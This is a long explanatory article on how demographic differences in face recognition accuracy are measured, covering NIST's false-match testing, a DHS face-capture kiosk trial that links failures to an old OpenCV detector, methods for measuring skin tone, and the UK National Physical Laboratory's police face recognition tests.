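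Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security that tested a leading commercial algorithm on a single group of volunteers. The algorithm's false match rate was about 100 times higher for pairs of the same age, sex and race than for random pairs.

If F_ij is the false match rate between a person from group i and one from group j, and w_i is the share of group i in the sample, the rate for random pairs is

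F_random = Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j F_ij

Suppose there are 50 groups of equal size, strangers within a group match once in 1,000 comparisons, and strangers from different groups never match. Only one random pair in 50 is from the same group, so the measured false match rate is 1 in 50,000.

Face recognition algorithms sometimes wrongly match people from different groups. In *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, Grother (2026) showed one algorithm's false match rates for men aged 20 to 35. It matched two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550 comparisons, a Ghanaian and a Nigerian about once in 2,400, and a Chinese and a Japanese man about once in 12,000, but a Ghanaian and a Pole no more than about once in a million.

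Random pairing can also distort the comparison of error rates between groups. If group A makes up 90% of a sample and group B 10%, a randomly chosen stranger is from A nine times out of ten. Suppose the software falsely matches strangers from the same group once in 1,000 comparisons and never matches strangers from different groups. The measured false match rate is then 0.9 in 1,000 for members of A and 0.1 in 1,000 for members of B. The rate seems nine times lower for B only because the test rarely compares members of B with each other.

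NIST researchers had studied this problem well before the 2019 report. In 2012, Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues, in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, tested a combination of three leading algorithms and changed only the make-up of the impostor pairs. Restricting pairs to people of the same race or sex changed both the estimated accuracy and the threshold needed to keep false matches at 1 in 1,000. Making the impostors more diverse also had systematic effects, but these did not follow one general rule. Choosing impostors who resembled the person they were compared with affected the results too.

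The right way to pair photos of different people in a test depends on how the system will be used. Someone who borrows a passport will probably choose one from a person of the same sex and a similar age and appearance, so testing a passport gate on random pairs makes it look more secure than it is. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* uses pairs of the same sex, age group and region of birth for its current verification results.

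### One threshold for everyone

Most face recognition systems apply a single match threshold to everybody because they can't adjust it to the person in front of the camera. Many academic studies instead set a separate threshold for each group, so that every group has the same false match rate, and then compare the false non-match rates, which can be misleading.

| Threshold | Error | Group A | Group B |
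|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 for both groups | False matches | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.60 for both groups | False non-matches | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.60 for A, 0.70 for B | False matches | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.60 for A, 0.70 for B | False non-matches | 1.2% | 1.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, members of group B are 100 times as likely as members of the other group to be matched to a stranger from their own group, and slightly less likely to be rejected when compared with their own photo. With a separate threshold for each group, the difference in false matches disappears and group B becomes slightly more likely to be rejected. Both halves of the table are correct, but only the single-threshold half describes a system that someone might install.

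Grother made this argument at a 2021 conference, as reported in Biometric Update's *NIST plans for further biometrics bias evaluation unveiled in EAB webinar*. One leading algorithm, from NTechLab, had a false match rate of about 1 in 33,000 for Europeans, 1 in 1,000 for Nigerians and 1 in 500 for Koreans. A test that set a separate threshold for each nationality would not have shown these differences.

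Grother and colleagues dismiss an earlier study of 724 people, although its sample was balanced by race and sex, partly because it compared false non-match rates at equal false match rates. The study also did not disclose how it paired the impostors.

### Comparing the worst group with the rest

NIST's verification table covers five regions, five age groups and two sexes, which makes 50 false match rates for every algorithm. To summarise them, NIST divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the rates:

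M = max(F_1, …, F_n) / (F_1 × F_2 × … × F_n)^(1/n)

If every group has the same rate, M is 1. For four groups with 10, 20, 40 and 320 false matches per million comparisons, the product of the rates is 2,560,000, its fourth root is 40, and M = 320/40 = 8. The worst group raises the ordinary average to 97.5, and dividing by that would give only 3.3. Dividing the worst rate by the best would give 32, but that figure depends heavily on the group with the fewest errors, whose rate is the hardest to measure.

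M can mislead readers who don't also see the group rates. If the best group's rate in this example fell to a sixteenth of its current level, the geometric mean would halve and M would rise to 16, although no group would be worse off. If all four groups had 320 false matches per million, M would be a perfect 1, as it would be at any other equal rate. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that NIST considered several measures in a 2022 draft and found none ideal, but preferred M.

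In the 2022 results, M for false matches ranged from just over 6 to more than 300, depending on the algorithm, while M for false non-matches was almost always between 1 and 2. Corsight announced that its software had equal false match rates for Black and white men and women. Its M for false matches was 20.63, so some group in NIST's test had a rate about 20 times the geometric mean. Corsight's claim could still be true, because the company chose which groups to compare.

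### The remaining differences

*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that demographic disparities persist in the verification results NIST updated in September 2026. In the June talk, Grother illustrated their size with a 2023 algorithm whose threshold was set for an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, which is more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men.

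In a search, the people in the database are the impostors. For software that makes these comparisons one by one, NIST (2022) gives a formula for the false positive identification rate of group i. When false matches are rare, it simplifies to

FPIR_i ≈ Σ_j n_j F_ij

where n_j is the number of people from group j in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, which NIST last updated in December 2025, works through an invented database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Women match each other once in 100,000 comparisons, men match each other once in 10 million, and women never match men. The rate is 20,000 × 0.00001 = 20% for women and 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.8% for men. If an operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database, about 200 of the women and 8 of the men will match someone, even though women are a minority of the database.

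NIST's search test uses a database of about 350,000 adults photographed at the border and searches it with 858,098 better photographs from application offices. The eight groups tested are men and women from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database return a match. At that threshold, one algorithm returned a stranger in about 40% of such searches for East Asian women, about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

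Part of the 200-fold difference arises because the database contains more East Asian women (94,115) than Eastern European women (27,994). Dividing each group's rate by its number of people in the database reduces the ratio to about 60. The same correction raises the ratio for West African women from NIST's reported 19 to about 50, because the database has only 10,675 of them. The correction assumes that nearly all false matches occur within a group, which NIST has found to be roughly true for these widely separated regions. It does not work for algorithms that adjust their scores to the contents of the database.

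An operator can reduce false matches by raising the threshold until the rate is acceptable even for the group with the highest rate, as NIST recommends. The system will then miss more people who are in the database. Operators can avoid some of these misses by choosing an algorithm whose false match rates differ little between groups, and the results show that such algorithms exist.

A new entry rule may also make future tables look more equal. Since October 2026, new participants in the search test must first reach a minimum accuracy in verification, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026). Less accurate algorithms tend to have larger differentials, so excluding them could narrow the published range even if no product improves.

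### The benefits of millions of photographs

Measuring a low false match rate requires a large group of people. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, a tester needs a million impostor pairs to expect 30 false matches, enough for a reasonably precise estimate. A group of n people yields n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so each group needs about 1,415 people, and 50 groups need more than 70,000. If the Homeland Security study's 363 volunteers were divided equally into 50 groups, each group would have about seven people and 21 pairs. Even NIST's estimates are less certain than the number of pairs suggests, because each person appears in many pairs.

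To test the effects of ageing, NIST had enough border photographs to build a database of 1.6 million, balanced by sex and age group. It then ran 3.8 million searches, also balanced by the number of years since the earlier photograph. This avoids the problem with the 2019 mugshots, where differences between groups might have been due to differences in elapsed time. Grother reports that one 2024 algorithm failed to find 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys ten years after they were photographed as young teenagers. The algorithm was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60.

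Publishing results by group may also influence what developers work on. Grother and colleagues observed that developers in the tests mainly wanted to lower their overall false non-match rate. NIST had been giving them demographic results since 2017, and planned new figures to push them towards equal false match rates. Some developers have since reduced their demographic differentials. The researchers could not say how large a differential is tolerable because nobody had formally specified this for any use, but NIST has since addressed the question in its digital identity guidelines.

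### Cameras, crowds and skin tone

These tests include only people whom a camera has already photographed. If a camera's field of view is too narrow and cuts off the top of a tall traveller's head, that traveller's face may never be compared. Grother and colleagues had no records of how people used the cameras, so they could not report such failures to acquire or how difficult people found the equipment. A later test of a face-capture kiosk measured these failures on volunteers.

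The people in the photographs were also mostly standing still for an official. NIST tests face recognition in video separately, but its demographic tables use still photographs and do not cover people walking through a crowd, which is where British police use live face recognition. Critics have objected that NIST's pictures are too good to represent real use. NIST replies that large differences in false matches occur even with good pictures, so poor photography can't be their main cause. This is a strong answer for false matches, but NIST accepts that poor pictures increase false non-matches and can do so unequally, for example by underexposing dark skin. It also accepts that poor pictures may widen or narrow the differences in false matches, depending on the algorithm. In the June talk, Grother showed that very low resolution and turned heads can make false matches more common. The demographic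 differences measured on visa portraits may therefore be larger or smaller than those from a street camera.

None of the four collections used in 2019 included measurements of skin tone. NIST did not estimate it from the pictures, because the software for doing so might work better for some groups than others. It therefore could not determine whether skin tone, face shape or the developers' choice of training images caused the differences between countries. East Asians' high false match rates suggest that dark skin is not the only cause, and the reversal of this pattern in some Chinese algorithms suggests that training matters.

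NIST's false match figures also don't measure what happens when a person reviews the results. In many police investigations, the software has no threshold and always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for an officer to examine. Every search for someone who is not in the database returns only wrong people, so the false positive identification rate is 100% for every group, and the outcome depends on the officer. Grother and colleagues did not test the officers. They advise anyone who runs a face recognition system to measure its accuracy on the photographs it will process.

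## A face-capture kiosk tested on 624 volunteers

NIST's tests use existing photographs, but an airport kiosk first has to take one. A failure to acquire occurs when the kiosk either takes no picture or rejects the one it takes, for example because its software finds no face. Cook and colleagues write that these failures were consistently the largest source of error in face recognition in earlier scenario tests.

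The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored a scenario test, published in 2025, that compared two travel kiosks on 624 volunteers. Both kiosks were already in limited use, and the test was meant to find out whether they were ready for wider use.

### Two kiosks and one group of people

Cook and colleagues call the kiosks System A and System B and don't name the products. System A guided each volunteer automatically and used a proprietary face detector. System B had an attendant, who only started the capture and told the volunteer when it was over. System B found faces using OpenCV, a free library of vision software, with one detector for faces seen from the front and another for eyes.

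The volunteers stated their age, gender, height and race. The researchers measured their skin lightness at both temples with a colour meter, and two reviewers noted from the images who wore glasses or headwear. Few volunteers gave a race other than Black or White, so the researchers merged those who did into a single group. The test therefore can't show how well the kiosks work for Asian travellers, for instance.

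The volunteers knew that the test simulated identifying many people quickly, but they didn't know how the kiosks worked. Each person used System A once and then System B once, which avoids the problem of repeated trials. The fixed order is a small weakness, though any practice on System A should have helped people with System B.

System A failed to acquire 2 of the 624 people (0.32%) and System B failed to acquire 44 (7.05%). One person failed on both kiosks, one only on System A, and 43 only on System B. If the kiosks were equally good, the 44 people who failed on just one would have split about evenly between the two. A traveller who fails must see an officer for a manual check, which is less convenient and can introduce human error.

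### Skin, glasses, head coverings and age

System B's failure rate was 9.40% for Black volunteers and 4.02% for White ones, and 9.59% for men and 4.82% for women. But a gap between two groups may come from something else that differs between them. For example, men are taller on average, and older people more often wear glasses.

Regression estimates the effect of each attribute with the others held fixed. Roughly speaking, it compares people who differ in skin lightness but are alike in age, glasses and everything else on record. Cook and colleagues used logistic regression, which works with odds, the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. Their equation for System B is

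ln(p / (1 − p)) = −4.23 − 0.63L + 1.92G + 1.90H + 0.52A

where p is the predicted chance of failure. L is skin lightness and A is age, both in standard deviations from the average volunteer. G is 1 for someone wearing glasses and 0 otherwise, and H does the same for head coverings. For a person of average age and skin lightness who wears neither, only the −4.23 is left, and p is 1.43%. Glasses multiply the odds by e^1.92, or about 6.8, which raises p to 9.04%.

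The researchers started with seven attributes and kept only those that improved the predictions enough to justify the added complexity, which excluded race, sex and height. Skin lightness therefore predicted failure better than race did, but with only 44 failures, the researchers could easily have missed smaller effects.

| Attribute | Observed failure rates on System B | Predicted rates, other attributes held fixed |
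|---|---|---|
| Skin lightness | 0% in one of the lighter bands, 17.74% in the darkest | 0.45% for the lightest skin, 8.03% for the darkest |
| Glasses | 3.26% without, 15.38% with | 1.43% without, 9.04% with |
| Head covering | 4.59% without, 24.05% with | 1.43% without, 8.89% with |
| Age | 4.40% at 31–45, 11.31% at 61 and over | 0.53% for the youngest, 4.40% for the oldest |
| Race | 4.02% White, 9.40% Black | Dropped |

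The paper's count of who wore what seems to have its "yes" and "no" columns swapped. It lists 429 people with glasses at System B and 195 without, and 545 people with a head covering and 79 without. Combined with the observed failure rates, those numbers would imply about 72 failures in one case and 135 in the other. The rates produce the correct total only the other way round:

- glasses: 15.38% × 195 + 3.26% × 429 = 30 + 14 = 44
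- head coverings: 24.05% × 79 + 4.59% × 545 = 19 + 25 = 44

So 195 people wore glasses and 79 had something on their head.

The predictions for skin lightness and age are for people who wore neither glasses nor a hat, which helps explain why they are lower than the observed rates. For people with glasses, the equation predicts failure rates of about 3% for the lightest skin and 38% for the darkest. Both figures depend on the assumption that glasses multiply the odds of failure equally for everyone. Cook and colleagues left out terms for combinations of attributes because, with so few failures, those terms could fit chance patterns. Travellers can't change their skin or age, but an operator can often ask them to take off glasses or a hat.

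### The same faces in two kinds of photograph

Cook and colleagues suspected System B's face detector. They could check because staff had taken an enrolment photograph of every volunteer before the kiosk test. These photographs were taken to the standard of an identity document, with the volunteers facing the camera in front of a grey background, with a neutral expression and no glasses or head coverings.

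The researchers ran three freely available detectors on these photographs and on System A's images, which covered 622 of the volunteers. They did not use System B's images because these would not have included the people it had failed to capture. The first detector was the OpenCV face detector that System B used, an older design called a Haar cascade, which looks for typical patterns of light and dark areas, such as eyes that are darker than the cheeks. The second came from the Dlib library and relies on the direction of edges in the picture. The third was a neural network that also runs in OpenCV. A detection counted only if the detector's box contained both eyes, the nose and the mouth.

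| Detector | Missed in enrolment photographs | Missed in System A's images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV, Haar cascade | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib | 0% | 4.02% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

The Haar cascade missed 2 people in the enrolment photographs and 52 in the kiosk images. In the kiosk images, its predicted failure rate rose from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest. The neural network missed none of 622 people, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5% overall and about 5% for the darkest-skinned tenth of the volunteers.

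Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias* presents the 24.34% figure as the failure rate of "the technology" for people with the darkest skin. The figure is a prediction for one detector on another kiosk's images, at the skin lightness of the darkest volunteer. Its standard error is 8 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 43%. The corresponding prediction for System B itself is 8.03%.

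Exposing the fault took both a diverse group and realistic conditions. The enrolment photographs included all 624 people, but two failures are far too few to reveal a difference between groups. If a tester had sent 50 light-skinned colleagues without glasses past the kiosk, the Haar cascade would have had an 87% chance of finding every face. In a crowd where 95% of people had a failure rate of 0.28% and 5% had a rate of 24.34%, the overall rate would be only 1.5%, which a customer might accept.

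Adding a few dark-skinned volunteers might not have helped much. At System B's predicted failure rate of 8.03%, ten volunteers with the darkest skin would have a 43% chance of all succeeding. A tester would need 36 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The volunteers had taken off their glasses and head coverings for the enrolment photographs, which must explain part of the difference between 0.32% and 8.36%. That can't explain the gap by skin lightness, because the predictions of 0.28% and 24.34% are for people who wore neither glasses nor head coverings at the kiosk. Background, pose, camera and supervision also differed, and the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered most.

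Dlib's predicted failure rate, by contrast, varied more with height than with skin tone. It rose from 0.32% to 5.91% with darker skin, and from 0.02% for the shortest volunteer to 22.80% for the tallest, possibly because of the camera's angle to tall people's faces. Testers could detect the height effect only because they had recorded volunteers' heights.

The Haar cascade probably explains most of System B's failures, since it failed at close to the kiosk's overall rate when run on another camera's images and had trouble with the same skin tones, glasses and head coverings. It did not reproduce the effect of age, which may have another cause in System B or may be due to chance. The kiosk's image-quality check could also have contributed. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) tested quality measures from a draft international standard. The overall quality score hardly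 varied with skin tone, but the measures for average brightness and evenness of lighting gave darker skin lower scores. A kiosk that rejected pictures on those two measures could turn away dark-skinned travellers even with a perfect face detector.

### Exposure

Cook and colleagues think skin lightness matters because of how it interacts with the camera. A camera sets its exposure automatically, often from the whole scene, in which case a dark face in front of a bright wall comes out too dark.

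Borek, Schwartz and Spooner measured this in *Evaluating Camera Performance in Face-Present Scenes with Diverse Skin Tones*, using two mannequin heads, one dark and one light, under identical lighting. A webcam that ignored faces when setting its exposure severely underexposed the dark head but not the light one. Two others detected the face and brightened the picture for it, which improved the face but made the surroundings look worse. With one of these two, the average colour error on a test chart beside the head was 20 for the dark head and 3.5 for the light one. In tests of three webcams and three phones with ten printed faces, errors in exposure and colour tended to grow, and to vary more between devices, as the skin became darker. Printed skin does not reflect light quite as real skin does, so these figures are only a guide to what happens with people.

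If a camera relies on a face detector to correct its exposure and the detector misses dark, underexposed faces, the camera could keep underexposing them because nothing would trigger the correction.

*Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) examined photographs taken under controlled conditions in a real operation and found that the brightness of facial skin still covered most of the scale from 0 to 255. It suggests a target range of 160 to 205, but the share of pictures within that range differed greatly between demographic groups. The paper proposes adjusting the light for each person until their face falls within the range, instead of using the same lighting for everyone.

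The dim-light results of Dooley and colleagues showed that harder conditions do not always widen the gap between groups, so a tester has to try several combinations of people and conditions.

### Four ways to measure skin tone

Cook and colleagues could separate skin lightness from race only because they had measured both. There are four common ways to measure skin tone.

A colour meter is a hand-held device that the tester presses against the skin. The one in the kiosk test lights a patch of 7 square millimetres with its own lamps, so the light in the room doesn't affect the readings. They convert to three numbers, L\* for lightness, a\* for redness and b\* for yellowness. L\* runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and most people's skin lies between about 23 and 66, according to Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy*.

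Fitzpatrick skin types are based on a question about sunburn, and range from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which is deeply pigmented and never burns. Doctors devised the scale in 1975 to choose doses of ultraviolet light for white patients, and added the two darkest types in 1988.

The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google uses, has ten colours from very light to very dark. A person picks the colour closest to their own skin, or a rater picks one for them.

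Finally, software can estimate skin tone from the pixels of a photograph. Many researchers then calculate the individual typology angle, the angle that gave such implausible values in *SAMA*:

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

With a b\* of 15, a lightness of 65 gives an angle of 45°, which counts as light, and a lightness of 35 gives −45°, which counts as dark. Redness does not affect the angle.

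### What Fitzpatrick types measure

*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these methods on 345 volunteers, 181 Black and 164 White. Four of the researchers later worked on the kiosk test, which used the same type of colour meter.

Estimates of skin lightness from ordinary photographs were poor. The pictures came from different cameras on different days, though always in the same building under standard office lighting. The lightness of one person's face varied by 38 or 39 points on average from picture to picture, three times the average difference between the Black and White volunteers. The estimates had a correlation of 0.45 with the colour meter's readings. This rose to 0.92 when the researchers used photographs from a single camera and corrected them using the grey background, so images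 can give good estimates if the tester controls how they are taken.

The volunteers answered the standard Fitzpatrick question about their own skin, but the resulting types accounted for only 48% of the variation in measured skin lightness. Whether a volunteer was Black or White accounted for 72%. Howard and colleagues found that Fitzpatrick type correlated more strongly with self-reported race than with measured lightness, and was only weakly related to lightness among volunteers of the same race.

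This matters for any test that uses the types to fill its groups or explain its results. A sample with equal numbers of each type can still contain few people with very dark skin. If a system fails because of dark skin, an analysis based on a poor measure of skin tone can wrongly attribute the failure to race.

Howard and colleagues demonstrated the second problem with a simulation. They generated similarity scores that depended on gender, age and measured lightness, but not on race, then ran a regression 1,000 times to select the attributes that best explained the scores. With colour-meter readings, the regression selected lightness in 97.2% of runs and race in 16.5%. With lightness estimated from the ordinary photographs, those figures were 29.2% and 99.6%. The simulation did not cover Fitzpatrick types, but the same thing can happen with any measure that correlates only weakly with lightness.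 If Cook and colleagues had used photographs instead of a meter, they might have attributed System B's failures to race, and its developers might have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

Howard and colleagues also object to assigning Fitzpatrick types from photographs, as the annotators for *Gender Shades* did, because a photograph doesn't show how skin reacts to the sun. Such labels record how dark a person looked to the annotators in that picture. Testers can still use them to check whether a system works worse for people who look darker, but can't convert them into measured lightness.

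Race did so well in this comparison partly because the sample contained only two groups, whose skin tone differs a good deal on average. It would probably be a weaker guide in a sample that also included many Asian and Hispanic people. Fitzpatrick types did better in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* (Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues, 2026), which found a correlation of −0.88 between self-reported type and the typology angle from a colour meter, clearly stronger than in the 2021 study. But it had only 52 participants and specially recruited people with very light and very dark skin, which tends to strengthen a correlation.

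### Raters and meters disagree too

The Monk scale improves on the Fitzpatrick types, but a subject's race still influences the ratings. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) had 1,523 people rate photographs of eight others whose skin they had measured. On the Monk scale, raters of every race placed White subjects about two steps lighter than Black subjects with the same measured lightness. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used only eight faces. In a larger experiment in which people rated their own skin, showing the scale on a white background instead of a grey one shifted the answers by 0.7 of a step. The paper also proposes a new ten-colour scale, based on 2,517 colour-meter readings. Ratings on this scale followed measured lightness more closely than ratings on the Monk scale,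 but the gap between Black and White subjects was the same number of steps.

The number of people counted as dark-skinned in a test can depend more on how dark skin is defined than on who takes part. In *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied several definitions of dark skin to the same 789 adults.

| Definition of "dark" | Share of the group |
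|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick type V or VI, judged by eye | 26% |
| Self-identified as Black or African American | 23% |
| One of the three darkest Monk tones | 16% |
| Typology angle below −30° | 14% |
| Typology angle below −50° | 7% |

In an earlier version of the paper, Lipnick and colleagues report that 41% of the people classed as dark by Fitzpatrick type were only medium on the Monk scale. The share of people below −30° also depended on where the skin was measured. It was 13.6% on the forehead and 5.1% on the inner upper arm. If a report gives the share of dark-skinned test subjects without the method and the part of the body measured, readers can't tell how dark the subjects' skin was.

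Different models of colour meter can give different readings for the same skin. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues measured their 52 participants with two commercial devices. Each device gave consistent results on repeated measurements, and both put participants in largely the same order from light to dark, with a correlation of 0.98 for lightness. But the typology angle was about 36 degrees lower on one device, which in the most extreme case gave a dark reading for someone who reported having very light skin. Draft US rules for testing pulse oximeters, finger clips that measure blood oxygen with light, require at least 12.5% of participants to have an angle below −50°. One device put 9 of the 52 people below that limit (17%) and the other put 2 (4%), so the same group would meet the requirement with one meter but not the other.

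This has little effect on the kiosk results, because Cook and colleagues measured everyone with the same model and compared the volunteers with each other. It would matter to another laboratory that tried to recruit people with skin as dark as that of the darkest volunteers in Cook and colleagues' study.

Meters also require the person to be present, so they can't be used on stored photographs. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) provides new labelled pictures and a program that estimates Monk tones from everyday photographs, but describes the task as unsolved. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), controlled experiments show that lighting, camera and background can shift a person's apparent tone by more than one Monk step.

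### Old detectors in OpenCV

Cook and colleagues recommend that software libraries phase out old detectors when a better one is about as easy to use. They note that developers download OpenCV's Python package more than half a million times a day, and that tutorials often teach the old detectors. They also say that customers who buy a face recognition system generally don't ask how well it detects faces.

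John Howard, who co-wrote the paper and is a co-editor of ISO/IEC 19795-10, the international standard for measuring demographic differentials, was blunter on LinkedIn. Biometric Update reports that he asked developers not to use OpenCV in any public application that deals with faces. The evidence doesn't support advice that broad, because the neural network that found every face also runs in OpenCV.

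OpenCV (2025) presented plans to move the Haar cascade and a detector based on the same method as Dlib's out of its main library, and advised developers to use deep learning instead. The plans were part of a general clean-up, and OpenCV did not link them to the kiosk test. Heise online's *OpenCV 5.0 brings LLMs to the Computer Vision Library* reports that version 5.0 has since come out, and OpenCV's *Object Detection (xobjdetect module)* now lists the cascade among the extra modules, which developers have to add themselves.

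Developers can still install the old detector, and kiosks that run earlier versions keep it until someone replaces it. Version 5.0 also no longer reads the file format of the neural network that Cook and colleagues tested. The kiosk test did not include the neural face detector in the new main library, so developers who switch to it would need to test it on a varied group of people at their own kiosk.

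## The UK police face recognition tests

British police use face recognition in three ways. In a *retrospective* search, officers compare a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, with a database of custody photographs, which police take of people they arrest. In an *officer-initiated* search, an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches the database on the spot. *Live* face recognition checks everyone who walks past a camera against a watchlist of wanted people and alerts officers to possible matches.

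The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, has tested software from four suppliers for these uses, with the same test population each time.

| Supplier | Use tested | Published |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | All three | March 2023 |
| Cognitec | Retrospective | December 2025 |
| Idemia | Retrospective, officer-initiated | December 2025 |
| Corsight | Live | March 2026 |

### 401 recruits and 180,000 custody photographs

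*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how the laboratory built its test set in July and August 2022 with South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. Agencies for actors and extras provided the adults, following the laboratory's requirements for gender and ethnicity. Most of the under-20s were police cadets, who are young volunteers. The participants were aged 12 to 76. The first report gives their number as 405, and the later reports give it as 401.

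| Ethnicity, as stated by the recruits | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53 | 45 |
| Black | 60 | 51 |
| White | 82 | 86 |
| Mixed and other | 8 | 16 |

The laboratory analysed only the first three ethnic groups. Mansfield explains that these are the largest in the population and in custody records, and that leaving out the others allowed the tests to include more people from each of the three. The tests therefore give no error rates for people of mixed ethnicity. The "Asian" category covers people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese origin, among others. NIST reports results for South Asians and East Asians separately, whereas a single average over 98 people from both regions could hide a difference between them.

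The Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 custody photographs of some 116,000 other people for the database, with about 30,000 photographs for each combination of the three ethnic groups and two sexes. The laboratory wanted a large database to produce more false matches to count, and a balanced one so that its make-up would not favour any group.

Staff took custody-style photographs of the recruits indoors, and also photographed them indoors and outdoors with a phone and ordinary cameras. The recruits took selfies too. If a picture was blurred or the person's eyes were shut, staff usually took another. Mansfield argues that comparing groups requires pictures of consistent quality, but accepts that the software may do worse on poorer ones. A real custody photograph may be years old, but all the pictures of each recruit were taken within a day or two, so the tests can't measure the effect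 of ageing.

The recruits agreed to the use of their pictures in later tests, so testers can compare suppliers directly on the same faces. But any peculiarity of the sample affects all four tests. If these 60 Black women happened to be unusually easy to tell apart from the women in the custody photographs, all four products would look better than they are.

### Cognitec and the Police National Database

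The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec software that police used to search the Police National Database, which forces across the country share. When a recruit was in the database, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. (In 28 cases where the first result looked odd, staff could mark the position of the eyes by hand and search again, as a police operator can.)

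The laboratory also applied a range of match thresholds to remove the weaker candidates. The table shows how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned a candidate.

| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men | Recruits in the database found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0% | 97.4% |
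| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 99.8% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black people was well over 100 times the rate for White people. The exact ratio means little, because one of the 82 White women caused all the errors for White people, which makes the standard error of the White rate as large as the rate itself. But the difference between White people and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance. Nearly all the errors for Black people involved women, which reporting only by ethnicity would have hidden.

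A threshold of 0.90 removed every false positive, but the software then found 98% of the Asian recruits who were in the database, 91% of the White recruits and 87% of the Black recruits, including 83% of the Black men. The laboratory considers a missed match less serious than a false positive for the person in the picture, who is treated as someone without a custody record. But the software would help the police less often when they are looking for a Black man.

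### Changing the mix of people searched for

The overall rates come from a roughly balanced sample, but the police do not search for equal numbers of Black women and White men. The laboratory therefore recalculated the results at threshold 0.70 for two other demographic mixes, one based on the 2021 census of England and Wales and one on arrests. The last six columns show who the top candidates were, all of them wrong because the database contained no correct match for any of these searches.

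| Mix of searches | Searches returning a candidate | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 34% | 20% | 19% | 37% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| Census | 15% | 17% | 15% | 15% | 5% | 33% | 16% |
| Arrests | 13% | 4% | 27% | 9% | 16% | 14% | 29% |

The first column is the overall rate, E = Σ w_g e_g, for each mix. In the arrest figures, 69.2% of people in the six groups are White men and only 1.0% are Black women. Taking the groups in the order of the table, the published error rates give

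0.7% × 48.0% + 7.2% × 38.6% + 1.0% × 71.6% + 8.6% × 26.8% + 13.3% × 14.9% + 69.2% × 8.4% ≈ 14%

which is within about a percentage point of the laboratory's figure.

Out of 1,000 balanced searches for people who aren't in the database, about 126 would return a Black woman as the top candidate and 14 a White man. With the arrest mix, about 12 would return a Black woman and 38 a White man. The laboratory concludes that the choice of people searched for can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm does.

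This is correct for the make-up of the candidates, but it doesn't make the algorithm's bias less important. With the arrest mix, Black women are 1% of the people searched for and 9% of the wrong candidates, while White men are 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the wrong candidates. Relative to their share of searches, Black women are more over-represented than in the balanced test. The risk also falls on people in the database, whom officers might investigate for a stranger's crime.

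The calculation changes the searches but leaves the database balanced. If the database matched arrest shares, its 180,000 photographs would include about 1,800 of Black women instead of 30,000. If false matches occurred only within a group, the false positive rate for Black women at threshold 0.80 would then fall from 9.9% to about 0.6%, and Asian men would have the highest rate, at about 2.3%. These are rough estimates, because some false matches cross groups and a larger database would raise all the rates. But they show that results from a balanced database aren't enough to predict which group will have the most false matches in use.

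Mansfield adjusted the database in the NEC test. He estimated false positive rates for a hypothetical watchlist of 10,000 people with the same demographic mix as the Metropolitan Police's arrests. At a low threshold of 0.56, the rate was 1 in 920 for Black women and 1 in 5,800 for White men. With a watchlist of 1,000 based on arrests in South Wales, no group had a rate above 1 in 30,000.

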